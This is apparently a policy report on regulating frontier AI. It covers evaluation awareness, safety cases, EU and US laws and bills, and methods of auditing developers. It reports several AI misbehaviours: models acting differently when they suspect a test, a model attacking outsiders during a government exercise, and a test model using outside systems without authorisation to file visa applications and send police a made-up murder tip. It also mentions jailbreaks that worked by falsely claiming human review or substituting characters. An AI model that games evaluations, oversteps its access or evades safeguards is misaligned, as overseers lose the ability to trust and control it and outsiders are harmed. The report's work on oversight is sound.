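More tests do not help if a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. In work described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

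Suppose Larkfield's model suspects it is being tested in 96% of its three million clean tests, and never misbehaves when it does. Only the other 120,000 tests give any evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The bound from those is 3/120,000, or one in 40,000, which is 25 times weaker than the official result. If the model suspected a test every time, Larkfield would learn nothing about its unsuspecting behaviour, however many tests it ran.

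That is a pessimistic assumption, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure how often Mythos 5.2 acted on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during each automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

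A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better than usual, which makes the results look too good, but it can also behave worse. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications for that belief invalid. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Without such a rule, a developer could explain away almost any bad result.

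Good results are open to the same doubt. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed AISI's exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

A developer could run the same scenarios twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and report the difference in the model's behaviour. A small difference would be mildly reassuring but not conclusive, since a capable model might recognise both versions as tests.

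### A safety case

In a safety case for alignment, a developer might claim that its model will not cause severe harm through its own misconduct. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, comes close to such a case. It describes specific pathways to harm, then gives evidence about earlier models, the monitoring of training, and the abilities a harmful model would need, such as keeping secrets. Larkfield would submit a similar document, with the test results and logs that support each step of the argument.

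This format lets a company combine pieces of evidence that are weak on their own. Suppose Larkfield's tests show a failure rate no higher than one in 1,000, and three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are unrelated, all three safeguards miss the same action only once in 1,000 times. The combined rate is one in a million, and Larkfield has shown this without running three million tests. But if the safeguards use similar AI models with the same blind spot, they all miss the same 10%, and the combined rate is one in 10,000.

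Larkfield could therefore submit a persuasive case that is wrong by a factor of a hundred because of one false assumption. Real cases contain mistakes too. Three days after publishing its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it.

The conclusions can also be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". The next month the model attacked outsiders during AISI's exercise. In September the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" because of that year's incidents, and Anthropic kept that rating for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic was right to change the rating when the evidence changed, but people who had relied on the June assessment were misinformed about the risk. Mowshowitz calls the company's judgements about its risk categories "a function of vibes",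 though he tentatively agrees that the risk is still low.

Outside readers can catch some errors. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, without testing the models. A reviewer who only reads the documents can find a gap in the argument, but not a test result that is simply wrong.

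### Would a standard certify false safety?

One view is that any alignment standard written now would give official approval to models that nobody knows to be safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in automated research, in which humans and AI agents both overlook a systematic error, the resulting safety assessment looks compelling, and the developer is wrongly confident that it has aligned the next model. The paper distinguishes this from a failure the developer knows about. A developer that wrongly believes it has succeeded will release a model it could otherwise have held back.

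A certificate would spread the mistaken confidence to customers, insurers and legislators. A government that had endorsed the "very low" rating in June would have made the same mistake. A pass mark would also lead staff to work on the faults it measures rather than those that nobody can measure yet.

Supporters of procedural minimums can accept all of this. AISI reasons that tracking what agents do and understanding incidents become more important because alignment "is not solved". Writing after the summer's incidents, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that developers must not gain capability by making models harder to scrutinise. A duty to test, monitor and investigate does not require anyone to know how to align a model, and it produces data that researchers could use to build better measures.

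Part of the dispute is about whether progress on measured faults carries over to unmeasured ones. Chen and colleagues found that models did better in open-ended audits as their benchmark scores rose. This is some evidence that it does, because they had not used the audits to choose the methods. But the audits covered the same ten faults as the benchmark, so they cannot show whether models improved on any others.

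The other part of the objection is about how people would interpret a certificate. A law could reduce this problem by forbidding developers from advertising compliance as proof that a model is safe. The objection about a false sense of safety is convincing against a general pass mark for alignment or a safety case that a regulator formally approves, but it is much weaker against required procedures. A safety case is still worth having if the regulator uses it to find weak assumptions and does not endorse its conclusion.

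### A specimen list

Larkfield would have to meet the requirements below before using a new model internally, and again before releasing it. "Evidence" means experiments, incidents or mathematics support the requirement. "Judgement" means the requirement is reasonable but nobody has shown that it works.

| Requirement | What Larkfield submits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test for each known fault on several benchmarks, including a secret one | Every run, including discarded ones | Evidence: working on one benchmark did not produce general improvement |
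| State the number of tests and failures, with the 95% upper bound | The calculation, and how Larkfield chose the scenarios | Evidence: the mathematics is sound if the tests are independent and realistic |
| Count misconduct even if the model thought the setting was simulated | Full transcripts | Evidence: Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking so |
| Seal off dangerous tests and check the seal | A record of the check before each test | Evidence: the 2026 incidents |
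| Investigate every incident and search old records for similar ones | A report on the cause and the repair | Evidence: Anthropic found its models' break-ins this way |
| Measure how often the model suspects a test, and what changes when it does | Results with and without obvious signs of a test | Evidence that suspicion is common; judgement about how to correct for it |
| Monitor agents inside the company, and test the whole monitoring system with planted misconduct | The share of planted misconduct that the monitors caught | Judgement: the limits of monitoring are poorly understood |
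| Keep severe misconduct below one in 1,000 tasks, at a set level of difficulty | At least 3,000 tests without a failure, or more if there are any | Judgement: the number is a choice about acceptable risk |
| Write a safety case, and revise it after any incident that contradicts it | The case, with a list of its assumptions | Judgement: a persuasive case can be wrong |

The first five could be fixed minimum requirements with penalties, because any frontier developer can meet them today. For the others, the regulator should start by requiring Larkfield to measure and report, and should respond to a bad result by opening an inquiry. The list does not require Larkfield to prove that its model has no hidden aims, because no developer can currently prove that. A law that demanded such proof would either ban every frontier model or lead companies to submit worthless proofs.

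## What laws, agreements and bills now require

European Union law already requires frontier developers that sell there to reduce the risks their models pose, and the European Commission can fine those that don't comply. Three American states mainly require developers to describe and publish their safety practices. The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. Members of Congress have proposed stronger duties, but none had become law by early December 2026.

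### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that normally begins at 10²⁵ training operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- test it with methods that reflect the state of the art, including simulated attacks
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks of developing, selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
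- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duties to mitigate risks and secure the model cannot be met by disclosure alone, so a provider that openly admitted to weak defences would still be in breach. However, the Act does not specify how small a risk must become or which attackers an adequate defence must stop. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

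The Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. Besides the security commitments described earlier, a developer that signs the safety chapter promises to set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and to apply them with a safety margin. It may develop, release or use a model only if the risks meet those criteria.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, signs the chapter and decides that a model with some skill in biology is acceptable only if its filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If testers get past the filters in 3% of attempts, Larkfield must improve them or hold the model back. But the Code does not set one figure for everyone, so a rival that chose 90% could release a model with identical test results. Both companies would have to justify their numbers, and the AI Office could challenge them.

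Developers may use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign it must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared in 2025, but it is still bound by the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. Those rules are in a separate part of the Act and cover uses such as hiring. The Omnibus did not relax the timetable for frontier models.

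### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they handle catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings, the frameworks must also cover other subjects, including independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

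Each company still decides how strict its framework is, so the law has substantive force only because the company must follow what it wrote. If the framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights and the company lets one person make a copy alone, the attorney general can sue.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have imposed a substantive duty, by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban.

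Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three states has a general rule requiring a developer's safeguards to be good enough for the danger.

### Federal orders and agreements

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, citing concerns that included its longer review period. The NSA, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA must build a classified benchmark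 to decide which models the scheme covers.

The order's binding instructions apply only to the government. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains that CISA must issue "Binding Operational Directives" to protect federal information systems. Developers have no duty to accept the invitation to a review, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming during the review. The pressure to take part comes from outside the order, mainly from the threat of export controls mentioned in the first section.

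#### The accord of 29 September

After the summer's incidents, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside assessments, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

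The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they also committed to "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

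Each company writes its own standards, and no court can enforce them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet the hiring deadline and have no findings for a year. Still, the dates give outsiders something definite to check, which earlier pledges often did not. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

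#### The October reporting requirement

The White House told all AI companies on 9 October to disclose safety incidents immediately and repair the damage, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026). The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had used outside systems without authorisation. The model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder.

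AiSeek, a news-summary site, calls the requirement mandatory but reports that the administration had not specified the penalties or how it would enforce the requirement. That leaves its legal force in doubt. A task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Companies that sell to the government or fear export controls may comply anyway. But it would be a mistake to count the requirement as law alongside SB 53 without an official text that identifies the authority behind it.

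### Bills with government-written standards

The clearest substantive security duty in these American proposals is in an expired bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced it in December 2024. Section 7 directed CISA to develop or identify cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights and other sensitive information, in coordination with the NSA, NIST and a new office in the Commerce Department. Section 8 provided that developers "shall implement" those standards.

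A developer would also have had to test its model before release, using an evaluation designed by the new office. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review the model and prohibited its release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risk. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

S. 5616 would have done little for alignment. Its evaluations could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so officials could not have required tests of whether a model deceived its developer. It also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", which arguably left out a model that a company used only for its own research. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, about two weeks after its introduction.

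Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, revived the idea of government-written standards in October 2026. She wants NIST to write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, including loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing environments. Under her plan, a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met those standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

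This proposal combines a minimum standard with something close to a licence, although an auditor rather than an official would make the first decision. It is still a set of principles, not a bill. The security part could work soon because NIST can start from RAND's security levels. "Measurable" standards for loss of control are much harder to set. Nobody can yet measure whether a model has hidden aims (see the previous section), so auditors would have to check the developer's tests and monitoring instead.

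### The FRONTIER Act and outside judgement

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose instead that licensed outside organisations judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate. In early June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which covered frontier safety along with subjects such as cybersecurity and the workforce. After criticism, they rewrote the frontier part as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is now before the U.S. House of Representatives.

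The bill, H.R. 9925, has three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer would also write, publish and follow a framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department. A "very large" developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the preceding 36 months, would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

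*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rewrite cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident do not require any harm. OpenAI's agents would probably have triggered a report in July because the bill lists "loss of control", although it does not define the term.

#### What an adequacy review could achieve

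At least every six months, an IVO would assess a company, including its internal use of models. It would check whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That benchmark is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion a year and an expected catastrophic loss of $40 billion. It passes because the benefits are larger. A $1 billion safeguard might halve the expected loss and would clearly be worth buying, but the benchmark does not require it. The definition also allows more danger the more useful a model is, even if the people at risk receive few of the benefits. A test based on feasible precautions would require the safeguard.

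If an IVO instead finds a company's safeguards inadequate and recommends repairs, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The company must send a report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. It must also publish a redacted version of the assessment. A company that does all this on time but makes only half of the repairs has probably not violated the section, which penalizes failures such as refusing access, missing a report or misleading officials, but not inadequate safeguards themselves.

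The Under Secretary could narrow this gap through the regulations the bill calls for on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says large developers' frameworks must conform to those requirements, but the section of the bill that creates the framework duty does not mention them, and its penalties are for violations of "this section". Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that makes compliance with the minimum requirements part of the duty.

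The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require new findings. The Secretary could make the restriction depend on whether specified safeguards were in place. This power is substantive, but it would not apply to a company with poor defences whose model posed no immediate threat.

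According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees the same day. The September version of the page lists no later step.

### A duty of care and the autumn proposals

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating another bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to people close to the talks, citing Reuters. The senators had not published a text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

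A duty of care is substantive, but its strength depends on wording that nobody outside the talks has seen. A duty to aim at preventing catastrophes might require little more than a sincere effort. A duty to take reasonable precautions would let a court find a whole industry careless, as Learned Hand did over the tugs' missing radios. Klobuchar insists that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

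Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government, along with compulsory independent audits. Two months later, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation in the House, rather than a bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

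All these proposals face political opposition. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in AI had made an earlier House report on it obsolete.

### Does any law require safety to be adequate?

Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded in mid-2026 that no existing or proposed US law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This is correct for the state laws. New York's original bill included such a requirement, but amendments removed it before the law took effect.

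It is also mostly right about the bills pending at the time. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, comes closer to requiring adequate safeguards. It would make the largest companies submit to a judgement of whether their safeguards are adequate, but would not legally require them to pass. S. 5616 did contain a duty to implement government standards, so it would be false to claim that nobody had ever proposed one.

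Ordinary negligence law does require reasonable care of every company, but like other forms of liability it normally applies only after harm has occurred.

The claim is wrong as a description of the law if it is extended beyond the United States, because the EU Act requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Code lets developers choose their own risk criteria, which could make the duty resemble SB 53 in practice. But the Commission can tell a provider that its criteria are too weak to satisfy the Act, whereas a company in California keeps its promise even if the framework it follows is weak. How demanding the EU duty is in practice depends on how the Commission uses enforcement powers that it gained only in August 2026.

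The table shows how this would affect Larkfield after extra training brings its model's total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. These results hold if the company's revenue stays at $300 million a year, its AI spending stays at $1.4 billion, and the final version of every proposal covers Larkfield.

| Instrument | Status | What Larkfield would have to do | Must its safeguards be adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
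| EU AI Act | In force | Mitigate systemic risks and secure the model | Yes, but the Act gives no exact level |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a transparency report and report incidents | No |
| September accord | Voluntary, and Larkfield has not signed | Nothing | No |
| S. 5616 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Follow federal security standards and test before release | Yes, for weapons and cyber risks |
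| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Publish and follow a framework, and pay for a yearly audit | No, because only very large developers face an adequacy review |
| Senate draft | No text published by mid-September | Design models to prevent catastrophes | Probably, depending on the wording |
| Cantwell's principles | Not yet a bill | Meet NIST standards and pass an audit before release | Yes |

Over 36 months, Larkfield would take in $900 million in revenue and spend $4.2 billion. That would put it far above the FRONTIER Act's test for a large developer but below both the revenue and spending figures for a very large one. Its model would therefore not be subject to the adequacy review, even if it were as dangerous as a richer company's.

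### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override state laws, which American lawyers call preemption. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and would also have affected state laws on other subjects. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated images, audio and video.

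Supporters of an override want companies to deal with one set of rules instead of many. Trahan's office noted that the California law on training data applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to frontier companies, while the draft would have placed such duties mainly on frontier companies. Rules can also differ because governments disagree. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with foreign approaches and finds that key definitions and scope are still in dispute.

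Opponents of preemption think Congress would be replacing working state laws with weaker federal ones. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. He argues, as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that states have protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Opposition crosses party lines. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calls federal preemption a "non-starter". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrides state laws so broadly.

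The case for uniform rules is weak when companies only have to disclose information. If California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, a company can report to both within 72 hours. It can generally write one framework that covers every subject on either state's list. Substantive rules could conflict more seriously. One state might require a company to monitor its staff in ways that another state's privacy law forbids, or two states might demand different designs for the same data centre. A uniform national rule would therefore be most valuable if Congress adopted a substantive minimum standard, and states would also have the least reason to object in that case.

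The sponsors narrowed the override of state law when they wrote the FRONTIER Act. It would now cover state rules on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, while states would keep their laws on children, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Public Knowledge, a group that had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal duties.

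Under the new wording, states could not require a developer to publish its security plan or hire an auditor, but a law that only required it to encrypt its weights does not seem to fall under any of the three headings. On a plain reading, California might keep the power to set a substantive security standard but lose the power to require an outside auditor to check compliance. A court would also have to interpret the ban on "new substantive obligations". The sponsors say the clause targets the three existing frontier laws, but a state could argue that obligations already in force are not new.

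A more serious problem is that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing these duties on any AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. Before its extra training, Larkfield's model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations. At that point, Larkfield would have had no federal duties for that model, and no state could have made it disclose catastrophic risks. Better training methods would widen this gap, and the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Congress could fix this by limiting the ban on state rules to developers that have federal duties, and by letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

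## How a regulator could check compliance

Whatever duty a legislature adopts, a regulator needs a way to check whether companies obey it. It can rely on their own statements or go as far as stationing an inspector in their offices. More intrusive methods catch more violations, but they cost more and expose more of a company's secrets. In their case studies of US security regimes, Mitch and colleagues found that even well-intentioned organisations may fall short of their obligations without a robust independent check.

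### What the company reports about itself

The least intrusive method is self-certification, in which an executive signs a statement that the company meets the standard. This costs the regulator almost nothing and gives it someone to hold responsible if the statement is false. But the executive may lie, or may sign a false statement in good faith because nobody inside the company has checked. In the early years of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the health department relied mainly on self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits of a sample in 2019 found failings such as missing multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

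In a document review, officials read the company's security plan, test results and safety case. They may notice a missing safeguard or a weak argument, but they cannot tell whether staff follow the plan. Suppose Larkfield has a written rule that two people must approve access to its model weights, but engineers routinely approve their own requests with a colleague's login. Officials would not discover this by reading the plan.

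Incident reports are more informative because they describe things that went wrong. Mitch and colleagues sketch a regime in which AI developers report serious security incidents within 72 hours and summarise lesser ones, such as attempted break-ins, every quarter. The summaries would include how long the company took to detect and respond to each problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses reports from power plants to decide where to send its inspectors.

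A company can report only the incidents it notices, and Anthropic took months to notice an intrusion by one of its own models. A clean record can therefore result from poor monitoring. If one developer reports 40 attempted break-ins in a quarter and a similar developer reports none, the regulator should probably visit the one that reported none.

### What employees report

Employees may know that a signed statement is false, and legal protection makes it safer for them to tell the regulator. Brundage points out that strong protection also makes silence more informative, since outsiders can expect to hear about flagrant violations.

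Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that Larkfield is flagrantly breaking a rule. With weak protection, an employee would report a real violation 20% of the time, and nobody makes false reports. If the regulator hears nothing, the chance of a violation is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%.

Without strong protection for whistleblowers, the regulator learns very little from the absence of a report. If strong protection raises to 80% the chance that someone would report a violation, the absence of a report lowers the chance of a violation to 8%.

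Employees can only report violations that they know about and recognise. A company could keep its worst practices within a small, loyal team, or give its staff shares so valuable that few would risk a scandal. Brundage suggests that bounties for whistleblowers, which have worked in finance, could also work for frontier AI. A bounty would at least offset some of what an employee stands to lose. The regulator still needs evidence of its own, because a whistleblower may be mistaken or malicious.

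### Frontier AI audits

An auditor can compare what a company says with its records, its systems and the accounts of its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of private auditors under public supervision. The auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

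The paper first argues that public information is a weak basis for checking compliance. Published test results rarely include the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The paper predicts that this problem will grow, because developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use and have good reason not to publish details that would help people defeat their safeguards. More capable models may also behave deceptively, which would make their outputs alone a poorer guide to the risk.

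Even an accurate finding can mislead if it covers too little of the company. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the well-controlled public model, while a riskier internal one has wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the system in use.
- Each component is safe when tested alone, but an agent that combines them over a long task is not.
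- The public service is well defended, while the computers that store the weights are not.

Auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. How much they can conclude depends on their access, which the paper divides into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper's cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

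| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with its filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
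| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion, compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

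AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can find mistakes and neglect. An AAL-1 auditor would take most of what the company says at face value and might conclude only that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to rule out deliberate deception even by a determined state, for example under an agreement between the United States and China.

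Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read an unredacted version of the evidence, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

An audit can also go out of date within days. The paper proposes that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on and withdraw the conclusion when one of them changes. They might examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release as it happens, and monitor the model's public behaviour automatically and continuously.

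A developer could pass an audit without being safe by negotiating a narrow scope or behaving well only in the areas it expects auditors to sample. The paper proposes letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope as they go. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may. A deeper problem is that auditors need a standard to audit against, and in California that would mostly be the company's own framework, even if that framework is weak.

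### Do auditors go soft on the companies that pay them?

Financial auditing gives good reason to be suspicious of evaluators who depend on the companies they assess. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals, and Brundage and colleagues cite them as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI evaluators are even more dependent, because a developer can withhold access to its next model as well as payment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC) to Provide Accreditation, Funding* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. Government institutes also run tests, so "entirely" is too strong, but the complaint is fair about most private evaluation.

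Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors' payment not depend on the result and that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit. Auditors would disclose their other financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving to or from a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient auditor. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises US financial auditors, would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

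They would also stop audit firms from depending heavily on one client, but this is difficult in such a small industry. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as the danger point. A firm that audits only frontier developers, all paying the same fee, needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%. If there are a dozen developers and each hires one auditor, only one firm can do this. The paper accepts that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms may need other business.

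Changing who pays the auditor is a better remedy than policing the auditor's relationship with the developer afterwards. A regulator could charge every developer a levy, choose the auditor and pay the bill. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if an auditor underestimates the risk. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that an independent clearinghouse accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence about which works, but at AAL-3 they insist that someone other than the audited company pay. A legal minimum standard should probably apply that rule at every level. A $1 million audit would cost Larkfield only a third of 1% of its yearly revenue.

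### Government testers and resident inspectors

A penetration test shows whether the defences work in practice, regardless of how the documents describe them. Government teams can use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of particular foreign states, and they can spend longer on a test than commercial teams usually do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months attacking a civilian federal agency's network, and got in. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months.

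Testers try only some of the possible routes of attack, so a failed attack is weaker evidence about a company's security than a successful one. A company can improve its chances of passing by excluding a vulnerable supplier from the test or by putting extra staff on alert when it knows the dates. It might also repair the flaws the testers found and leave similar ones elsewhere. The regulator should therefore set the scope itself, keep the timing secret and test again later by a different route.

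In model testing, government staff examine the AI system itself. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes one example, in which the US government's testing centre worked with Anthropic. Testers found they could get past the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in it. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

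Evaluators have to contend with small samples and models that recognise a test, and they may also be testing the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, or update the model halfway through an evaluation, without telling anyone. A dishonest developer could deliberately submit its best-behaved version. It could also train the model on the evaluators' questions. Evaluators can check for this by planting distinctive phrases in the questions and testing whether later models have learned them.

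The most intrusive method is to keep an inspector on the premises, as US regulators do at nuclear power plants and the most important banks. An embedded inspector would have at least an ordinary employee's access. She could attend meetings where managers decide whether to delay a release. She could also see which safeguards staff skip when a deadline approaches, which documents are unlikely to record.

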